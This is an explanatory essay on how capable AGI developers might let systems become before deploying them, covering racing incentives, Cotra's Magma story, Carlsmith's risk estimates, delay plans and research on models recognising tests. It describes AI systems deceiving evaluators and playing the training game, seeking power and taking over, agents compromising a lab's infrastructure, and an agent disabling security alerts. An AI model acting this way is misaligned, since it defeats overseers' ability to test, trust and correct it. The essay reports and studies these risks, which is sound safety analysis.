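# How capable developers would let early AGI systems become before deploying them, and what drives the choice

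## What does it mean to deploy an early AGI system?

Early artificial general intelligence, or early AGI, means the first AI systems that match skilled people across most cognitive work but don't far exceed them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others say they aim to build AGI. A developer that succeeds will have to decide how capable to let its system become before putting it to work, and whether to stop before it could threaten the people who run it.

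Suppose a company's newest model could do most of its researchers' work. The company can train the model further and probably get something stronger, use it in its own laboratory, or sell access to customers. It can also do all three at once, or wait. A rival is perhaps a few months behind, and nobody at the company is sure how the model would behave with more freedom than it had in tests.

In a milder version of this case, Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October.

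### Three decisions

Scaling means making a system more capable by using more training compute (processing power), more data or better methods, or by giving the system more computing time when it runs. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, especially for that company's own research. External release means giving access to customers, selected partners or the public. News coverage tends to treat external release as the most important step, understandably, since it is the only one outsiders can observe directly.

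A model can do harm well before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor.) The damage arose inside the company, so a rule that covered only release would not have applied.

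Internal deployment can also speed up scaling, because a model that does useful AI research helps the company build a stronger one sooner. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. A company could get far into this process without releasing anything.

Experts have agreed more strongly on checks before deployment than on the pace of scaling. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. Of the 50 proposals in the survey, the one that developers should avoid sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%, though respondents still leaned in its favour on average. The paper gives the proposals' abstract wording as a likely reason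 for such high agreement. It is also easier to agree that a company should run an assessment than to agree on what it should do when the result is bad.

A developer's capability frontier is the highest capability level it has built or deployed. Its safety range is the level up to which it can build and deploy systems safely. A developer whose frontier has moved outside its safety range is taking a risk, even if it doesn't know it. It can avoid this through capability restraint, which means choosing not to build or deploy a system that it could, or it can try to widen its safety range. Widening the range imposes a safety tax, which is the time, money or performance the developer gives up to make a system safer. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

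The danger has two parts, misalignment and loss of control. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance, and its developer can retrain it. Loss of control requires a system with enough ability and access to overcome people's attempts to stop it.

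### A ladder of five levels

"AGI" is too loose a word to mark the point at which a developer should worry. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* notes that no definition has general acceptance, and itself settles for systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask for much more: a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain. A system could meet the looser definition and fall far short of the stricter one. It is more useful to separate five levels by what a system can do:

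1. A useful assistant completes defined tasks on request, and a person directs and checks the work.
2. A research automator does much of the work of AI research, including work that used to take experienced staff days or weeks.
3. A test-aware system understands its situation well enough to behave differently when someone is testing it.
4. A group of potentially disempowering systems could, acting together, take control away from humanity if they pursued that end.
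5. A vastly superhuman system is far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

The test-aware level depends on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is, how people train and use it, and what circumstances it is in, along with its ability to act on that knowledge. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is one part of situational awareness. It matters to a developer's decision because safety testing relies on the model behaving similarly during the test and afterwards.

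Researchers dispute the order of the middle levels. A model may not need much research talent to notice that a prompt looks like an exam, so test-awareness could well come before research automation. A model's ability to disempower people depends not only on how clever each copy is, but also on the number of copies, their access to money and infrastructure, and the strength of human defences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly grant that some level of general or specific capability other than AGI might confer what they call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for whoever controls the AI to dominate everyone else.

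Forecasters divide the upper levels in yet another way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi uses "superintelligence" for a system that can fully automate AI research, treats the ability to do all digital tasks as a further milestone, and warns that people who argue about dates often have different events in mind. Early AGI, as defined above, would be at least a research automator. Much of the disagreement is about whether it would also be test-aware or potentially disempowering.

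Real models also perform at different levels on different tasks. thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. That is a reviewer's impression, but OpenAI's internal measurements also show uneven ability within a single research operation. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working on their own was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a company waited until its model was human-level at everything before worrying, the model would by then be far above human level at many things.

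### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

The best-known yardstick is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take (for some tasks it has only estimates). It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

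P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace a professional for a working day. The professionals whose times define task length start each task with little context, like a new hire, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work.

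A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data to put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 80% success, the horizon is about 70 minutes. When METR later added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, it warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite has too few long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

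In a reanalysis of these numbers, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A second reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore better established than the horizon lengths, which makes it hard to place a model on a capability ladder.

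METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

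Figures from inside the companies are more modest than the benchmark horizons. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Using the same data, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting in their favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. His estimate from similar Google data is about nine minutes. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long.

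OpenAI's 46% and Naam's 16 minutes are consistent because success falls off slowly as tasks lengthen. An agent can complete nearly half of the half-day tasks and still fail too often on short ones to go unchecked. Part of Naam's gap also comes from the unit of measurement, since an expert in a given area can finish a benchmark task perhaps ten times faster than METR's professionals. That still leaves a gap of three or four times. Benchmark horizons therefore seem to overstate how much real research a company can hand over to agents, though the internal numbers are also rising quickly.

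The Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score from the research group Epoch AI, gives a broader view of the trend. Anthropic keeps its own version, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models have climbed on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed.

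METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with wide uncertainty. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

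It also matters how much of the research models lead rather than assist with. In a forecast quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and predicted that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That implies people still led it in late 2026, and The Indian Express also reports that human researchers remain in control of the process. METR's interviewees in the autumn said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals also seems hard to reconcile with a twofold gain for the company.

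This evidence suggests that the strongest systems of late 2026 are more capable than a useful assistant and do a substantial part of a research automator's work, though unevenly and under supervision. These figures don't measure whether a model can tell when it is being tested, or what many copies of it could do against human opposition.

### Weak coordination

Rivals influence a developer's three decisions. Suppose that companies A and B both have the model from the opening case, and that A has a small lead, with a capability frontier a few months ahead of B's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. If both companies hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) A does better by racing whatever B does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. The same is true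 for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back.

They could avoid this by agreeing to hold back, provided each could check on the other. Weak coordination is the condition in which developers or states cannot reliably make, check or enforce such agreements. Checking is hard because scaling and internal deployment happen out of sight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". OpenAI, by contrast, published one internal measure of training progress in November as a step towards common limits. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the data put OpenAI's next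 internal model ahead of the released GPT-6.2.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this table to reject it. They argue, mainly about states, that racing carries far larger catastrophic risks than its advocates admit, that the winner may not dominate the loser, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. A's choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes about B, and A may never have seen B's most capable model.

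## How far have researchers expected developers to go?

Few researchers have predicted outright that developers will build systems able to overpower humanity. Most have described what would follow if companies behaved in a certain way, or how long companies could hold back if governments supported them. Readers can easily mistake the assumptions in these arguments for forecasts.

### Racing forward

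In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out what would happen if companies did not hold back at all. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, argued that misaligned AI would more likely than not take over from humanity if three assumptions held:

1. Companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
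2. A known training method scales far. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score, eventually produces models that can advance science on their own, provided the tasks are varied enough and people do much of the scoring.
3. Companies make a naive safety effort. They work hard on everyday good behaviour but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

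She told this as a story about a company called Magma and its model, Alex. Because Magma is racing, it wants a model that finds creative ways to reach difficult goals, not just one that imitates people or excels in one narrow field, and its training method produces one. Magma's staff reward whatever looks good to them, and since people make systematic mistakes, Alex sometimes gets more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. If Alex understands how its training works, it learns to look safe and passes every test Magma can devise.

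Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. The copies design better chips and training software, which lets Magma run more and better copies. Magma's staff gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. Eventually Alex can achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, by taking control than by continuing to cooperate.

The argument needs all three assumptions. If Magma stops earlier, Alex can't take over. If the training method stalls, Magma never builds Alex, and if Magma uses better safety methods, Alex may not aim to take over. Cotra said she adopted the racing and naive-safety assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them.

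She wrote that many safety researchers hoped companies would keep advancing until they reached a dangerous zone and then pause, but she was "substantially less optimistic". She expected that if enormously powerful systems are possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build them, and everyone else would feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thought people could coordinate to be more careful, but only with a lot of preparation and broad agreement about the risks.

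This is a much weaker claim than the assumption. A company with a year's lead could feel the pressure and still pause for six months. But the assumptions also support each other. If the least cautious developers set the pace, the others have less time for unusual precautions. Someone who accepts the first assumption should therefore consider the third, a naive safety effort, more likely.

For simplicity, Cotra also gave the story a clear moment when Magma takes Alex out of the laboratory. She expected real companies to train and improve their models continuously over many years, with no real line between using one model and training the next. That seems worse for anyone hoping for a pause, because the company would make a long series of small, similar decisions rather than a single decision to enter the dangerous zone.

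### Why would anyone deploy an unsafe system?

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from the opposite presumption, that people will avoid using technology they can't make safe. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Safety failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. A developer of dangerous AI would also worry that its own staff and their families might be among the victims.

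He writes about a class of systems he calls APS, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or scientific research. It makes and carries out plans that reflect a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power would allow it to do. An APS system could be an early AGI or a specialized system.

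Carlsmith draws a developer's decision as a diagram, which he calls a toy model. It can also be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that the system won't seek power in unintended ways once in use. Let *G* be the net benefit to the developer if it doesn't, *M* the net result if it does, and *W* the value of the best alternative, such as more testing. The developer deploys when

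*pG* + (1 − *p*)*M* > *W*

*M* need not be a disaster from the developer's point of view. A misaligned system could earn money for years before causing trouble, which the developer might expect to contain. Carlsmith identifies four factors that could push developers to deploy.

A developer gets the profit from a risky system but bears only part of the loss, so *M* looks better to the developer than to society. Competition lowers *W*, since a developer that waits may lose its position. Carlsmith qualifies this by noting that drug companies also gain from being first but haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have set a high enough minimum standard.

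Once some developers can build APS systems, more will follow, and they will differ in caution. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Their chances wouldn't be independent, as Carlsmith notes, because a safety problem that is easy for one developer may be easy for all of them.

**Bottlenecks on usefulness.** Nobody will knowingly deploy a system that ignores instructions or obviously fails its tests, but the remaining systems are useful and hard to turn down. Carlsmith imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees smarter than humans. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for their users, but they would seize power if they got the chance. During a pandemic, people would feel strong pressure to use them.

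A misaligned system with long-term aims has a reason to seek deployment, because deployment gives it influence. If it can work out what its testers are looking for, it can deceive them and raise *p* without being any safer.

### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the previous premises were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

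| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would stay aligned in use than ones that wouldn't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
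| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

The premise about trillion-dollar damage comes closest to a forecast of developers' behaviour. Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that, if safe systems were much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, somebody would deploy the unsafe ones and they would do enormous damage. He didn't put the figure higher mainly because he hoped people would respond to earlier incidents, the systems' abilities might be limited, and everyone would have a strong interest in avoiding such damaging mistakes.

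His 5% total is low partly because he gave only 40% to the premise about difficulty. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He was fairly pessimistic about developers if the danger proved hard to remove, so the 5% doesn't reflect great confidence that they would hold back from something they knew to be dangerous.

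The estimate is uncertain. In a note from May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%, but he chose those numbers to be consistent with the others. Treating the first premise as certain means dividing the original product by 0.65, which gives about 8%.

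Carlsmith gives reasons why his estimate could be too low or too high. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low. Catastrophe could also happen without every premise holding, so the product of the probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI in general. The estimate could instead be too high because the whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

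### How long would a cautious developer wait?

Waiting is one option among several in Carlsmith's inequality. For a developer that takes the danger seriously, its value depends on who else is about to deploy. Cotra left this problem to her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who calls it the deployment problem. In this problem, a company believes it is close to building an extremely powerful system. Deploying too quickly could cause a global catastrophe, but somebody less careful could cause one while the company waits, and it can't reliably measure either risk.

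Suppose the company puts the risk from its own system at 5%. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 50% chance that a careless rival will deploy first, with a system that carries a 20% risk. Waiting then carries a risk of at least 10%, so the company deploys. If the rival had only a 10% chance of deploying first, it would contribute 2 percentage points to the risk of waiting. If the extra time also let the company cut its own risk to 1%, the total would be about 2.9%, and the company would do better to wait.

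The case for deploying in this example depends on the unstated premise that the company's system would prevent the rival's from doing harm. It might do so by finding security holes before the rival's system could exploit them, or by helping a government detect dangerous projects. If the rival deploys anyway and nothing contains its system, the company has only added its own risk to the rival's. The company also judges the safety of its own system, and has an obvious interest in judging it safer than everyone else's.

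*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, presents this problem as a story with two endings. A leading American company finds evidence that its best model, which does most of its AI research, is misaligned. A Chinese competitor is close behind. In the race ending, the company keeps using the model, and the model's successors eventually wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the company restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds with systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humans stay in control, but a small group holds a great deal of power.

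Even the slowdown ending leads to vastly superhuman AI. The company holds back long enough to change how it builds its systems, then continues. On this account, the important questions are how long a developer waits before going further and whether it uses that time well.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, tied the amount of time to politics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out plans that need progressively less political will:

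| Plan | Who supports delay | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several states, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little institutional support | A limited share of computing power |

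Plan A allows a delay 13 to 60 times as long as Plan C does. Under Plan C, the company tries to hand work over to AI systems quickly, using methods that Greenblatt expects could be "janky". The plans are for different circumstances, so they aren't predictions that any of the delays will happen. But they imply, as a rough rule, that without help from governments, a developer that wants to stay ahead can delay for about as long as its lead lasts.

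Some of the people behind *AI 2027* have since argued for the most ambitious kind of delay, in a proposal also called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes a joint regulatory regime for AI as central to the plan. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo's terms would require developers to publish what they do in their frontier training centres, let several companies in different countries reach similar capability levels, and allow each side to destroy computing power built after the deal if the deal collapsed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. But that record covers only the path up to 2026, and accuracy about the pace of AI progress is only weak evidence about which ending a company would choose. The scale of the new proposal suggests that its supporters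 don't expect companies to wait long voluntarily.

### Would warning incidents stop them?

Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, was more hopeful. He argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Presumably they wouldn't keep building systems that failed repeatedly in the same horrible way. Weak systems would also lie clumsily or try to escape containment while staff could still catch them, which would give researchers time to find a remedy.

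Carlsmith agrees that such incidents are likely and would be valuable, but he doubts that they would be enough, because noticing a problem doesn't solve it. If a developer penalises a model for lying, the model may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable models can also better predict what their overseers will catch, so incidents may become rarer even if the underlying problem remains. A developer could then conclude that the early failures came from stupidity and that its newer models no longer have the problem.

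Other developers see the danger and go ahead anyway, which Carlsmith compares to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be immediate and easy to trace to its source. This difference seems important, because a company that loses control of its own computers has a much more direct reason to act than one that emits carbon dioxide.

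Cotra argues that evidence about safety could be ambiguous. If developers find bad behaviour in early models, train it away, and find less and less of it in later ones, optimists will say that safety training works, while pessimists will say that the models have learned what the tests look for. Both groups would have expected this record, so they could keep disagreeing about it for years. Since powerful models could cure diseases and win wars, she expected strong pressure to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically.

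Warnings probably stop particular activities, as when OpenAI shut down its compromised training service in July 2026. But the developer can fix the specific fault and resume, so such a pause isn't enough to change the capability level at which it finally stops. Garfinkel's argument is strongest if the faults keep recurring visibly, and Carlsmith and Cotra both give reasons why they might not.

### Do unsafe products sell?

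Developers might also stop because customers don't want what they are building. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society much as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They think safety helps companies succeed, and they compare four makers of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was also aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave its case open.

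Four companies are a small sample, and the outcome depended partly on a regulator taking away Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets alone often fail to ensure safety. The American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries all had races to the bottom on safety, which regulation ended by making companies bear the cost of accidents. They think social media turned out worse, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm. They therefore expect races in some sectors and not in others, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

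Cotra gives the best reply. Customers won't buy a model that visibly misbehaves, for example by insulting users or deleting a company's code, so developers have a strong reason to train such behaviour away, and she expects them to succeed. But customers would also buy a model that behaves well because it understands what people reward, so commercial pressure would favour good everyday behaviour without ruling out a later attempt to take control.

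Narayanan and Kapoor would expect organisations to extend trust gradually, letting a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical settings. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early. They treat deliberate deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by inspecting a model's internals, using other AI systems to help detect it, and relying on further defences outside the model. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

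Both sides accept that good behaviour at low stakes is some evidence about behaviour at high stakes, but they disagree about how strong that evidence is when the system may know whether the stakes are high. If the evidence is strong, commercial caution will keep developers roughly inside their safety range. If it is weak, a developer could leave that range even though its customers are satisfied and its record is clean.

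### Does slow adoption keep the danger small?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that capable models take a long time to affect the world. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building applications and adopting them, each of which has its own speed limits. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool, made by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

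General use can also look faster than it is. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. The work-hours figure predates the agents of 2026, so it is a poor guide to current use, but the point about reorganisation doesn't depend on it.

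This is a good argument against sudden change in hospitals and courts, but it is weaker inside an AI company. A developer using a model for its own research doesn't need a medical regulator's permission or customers' trust, and its staff know the technology better than anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant. Internal deployment weakens this separation between methods and deployment, because the people improving the methods are also the first users.

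The best answer in "AI as Normal Technology" is that capability isn't power. A model that speeds up research still has to acquire money, access and influence before it can threaten anyone, and people can restrict all of these. The paper also predicts that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. But it concedes that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without really checking them or loses out to "a less safe solution". It therefore favors monitoring, auditing and automatic limits. Even so, the concession implies that competition can weaken human control even if AI is a normal technology.

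### What would count as evidence?

The central claim in Cotra's story is almost impossible to test directly, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to overthrow humanity, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a fake one. Several of the story's claims about people and institutions are easier to check.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals will keep developers from pausing in the dangerous zone (Cotra) | A leading developer stops scaling at a dangerous level, with rivals close behind, and stays stopped until it has better safeguards |
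| Deployed power-seeking systems will cause over $1 trillion of damage if safe ones are much harder to build (Carlsmith, 65%) | Safe systems prove much harder to build, and total damage by 2070 stays far below that sum |
| Without government help, delay lasts about as long as the developer's lead (implied by Greenblatt) | A company acting alone holds back for much longer than its lead |
| AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Organisations hand many consequential decisions to modern AI within a few years |
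| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Models clearly beat teams of trained forecasters, or win persuasion experiments in which agreeing costs people something serious |

Narayanan and Kapoor object to testing persuasion by having a model persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Even a model that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not settle their prediction. The adoption test should count how much consequential work AI does, since the number of people who have tried it can rise quickly while hours of use stay low.

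The predictions about pausing are harder to check, because a delayed launch doesn't show that a company has stopped training a model or using it internally. A developer would still be racing forward by Cotra's definition if it kept a model from customers for six months but used it to build the next one.

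## Would early AGI systems understand their situation?

A developer that wants to stop before its systems become dangerous relies largely on tests to find out how close they are. If a system can recognise those tests and change its behaviour, it could become dangerous while its test results still look good.

### Four parts of situational awareness

Situational awareness is easier to measure in parts, because a model can have some of them and lack others:

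1. The model knows that it is an AI model.
2. It knows how people train and use it, and what it can and can't reach.
3. It recognises tests, which is evaluation awareness.
4. It acts on this knowledge, for example by behaving more carefully during a test.

"Knowing" here means using information reliably. It doesn't require conscious experience.

In early 2023, models had little beyond the first part. In *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk to AI researchers, Cotra (2023) said the models consistently described themselves as AI models but couldn't reliably write code to access themselves through OpenAI's programming interface. She expected the other parts to develop gradually, as arithmetic had. Small models had memorised sums such as 2 + 2 = 4, and larger ones seemed to have learned something closer to a method.

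Long, useful tasks tend to require the first two parts. Suppose a company asks an agent to run an experiment over three days. The agent has to know that its training data ended months ago, so the newest version of a software library may be unfamiliar. It also has to know which computers it may use, who can approve an expensive step, and whether it is changing an original file or a copy. An agent that gets such facts wrong can do damage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was asked not to send Slack messages, thought this included monitoring notifications, and disabled security alerts as a result.

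Cotra argued that training favours this knowledge too, since facts about a model's own circumstances help it predict better and earn more reward. An audience member suggested keeping a model from knowing whether it was still in training. She agreed developers could try, but said a widely used model would come across many clues to the date and to its own effects on the world. Developers would also want to tell it more, because that would usually make it more valuable.

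The three-day experiment doesn't require the agent to recognise tests, but test recognition draws on the same skills. Noticing when a tool's reply contradicts an earlier one makes an agent a better engineer, and according to OpenAI, models also use such inconsistencies to spot artificial environments.

### Why good results could mislead

A model with all four parts could behave like Alex in Cotra's story and look safe until it can gain more by taking control. In her talk, Cotra called this "playing the training game." The model needs to know how much control people still have, but it doesn't need to know exactly when training ends.

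She illustrated the problem with three hypothetical trends, each of which has a hopeful and a worrying explanation.

| What the developer sees | Hopeful explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models need fewer examples to learn good behaviour, perhaps three instead of tens of thousands | Large models are naturally inclined to be safe | Large models work out faster what people want to see |
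| A coding model trained with quick code reviews also avoids faults that only a long review would find | The model acts as if someone is always checking carefully | The model has learned how good the company's best review is, and avoids only what that review would catch |
| Training a model not to manipulate users also stops it from inserting bugs in code | The model has become helpful in general | The model can anticipate what else people will test |

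A test result helps a developer choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model would pass the test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to about 83%. If an unsafe model recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, the chance stays at 50%.

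By this argument, passing such a test is weak evidence that a model is safe. But an aware model would be unsafe only if it also had an unintended aim, which awareness alone doesn't give it. Cotra still wanted developers to run such tests. She suggested that they also examine models' internals and keep some models largely unaware of their situation, so that they could test those models without this problem.

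### Can models recognise tests?

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. It covered seven components of situational awareness, and in one task, models had to judge whether short excerpts came from a test or from real use (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a larger test of that one ability. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half of them from tests and half from real use. They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Human reviewers did better, scoring 0.996 on agent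 tasks. All the models guessed "test" too often.

Li and colleagues, including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Because a question that works well on one model can work badly on another, they chose up to five questions separately for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

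These scores measure what a model can do when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the model's answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test while working on the original task. Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning for remarks about tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used an AI judge for this, instructed to ignore stock phrases such as "I'll help with this task" and count only clear signs that the model thought it was being assessed.

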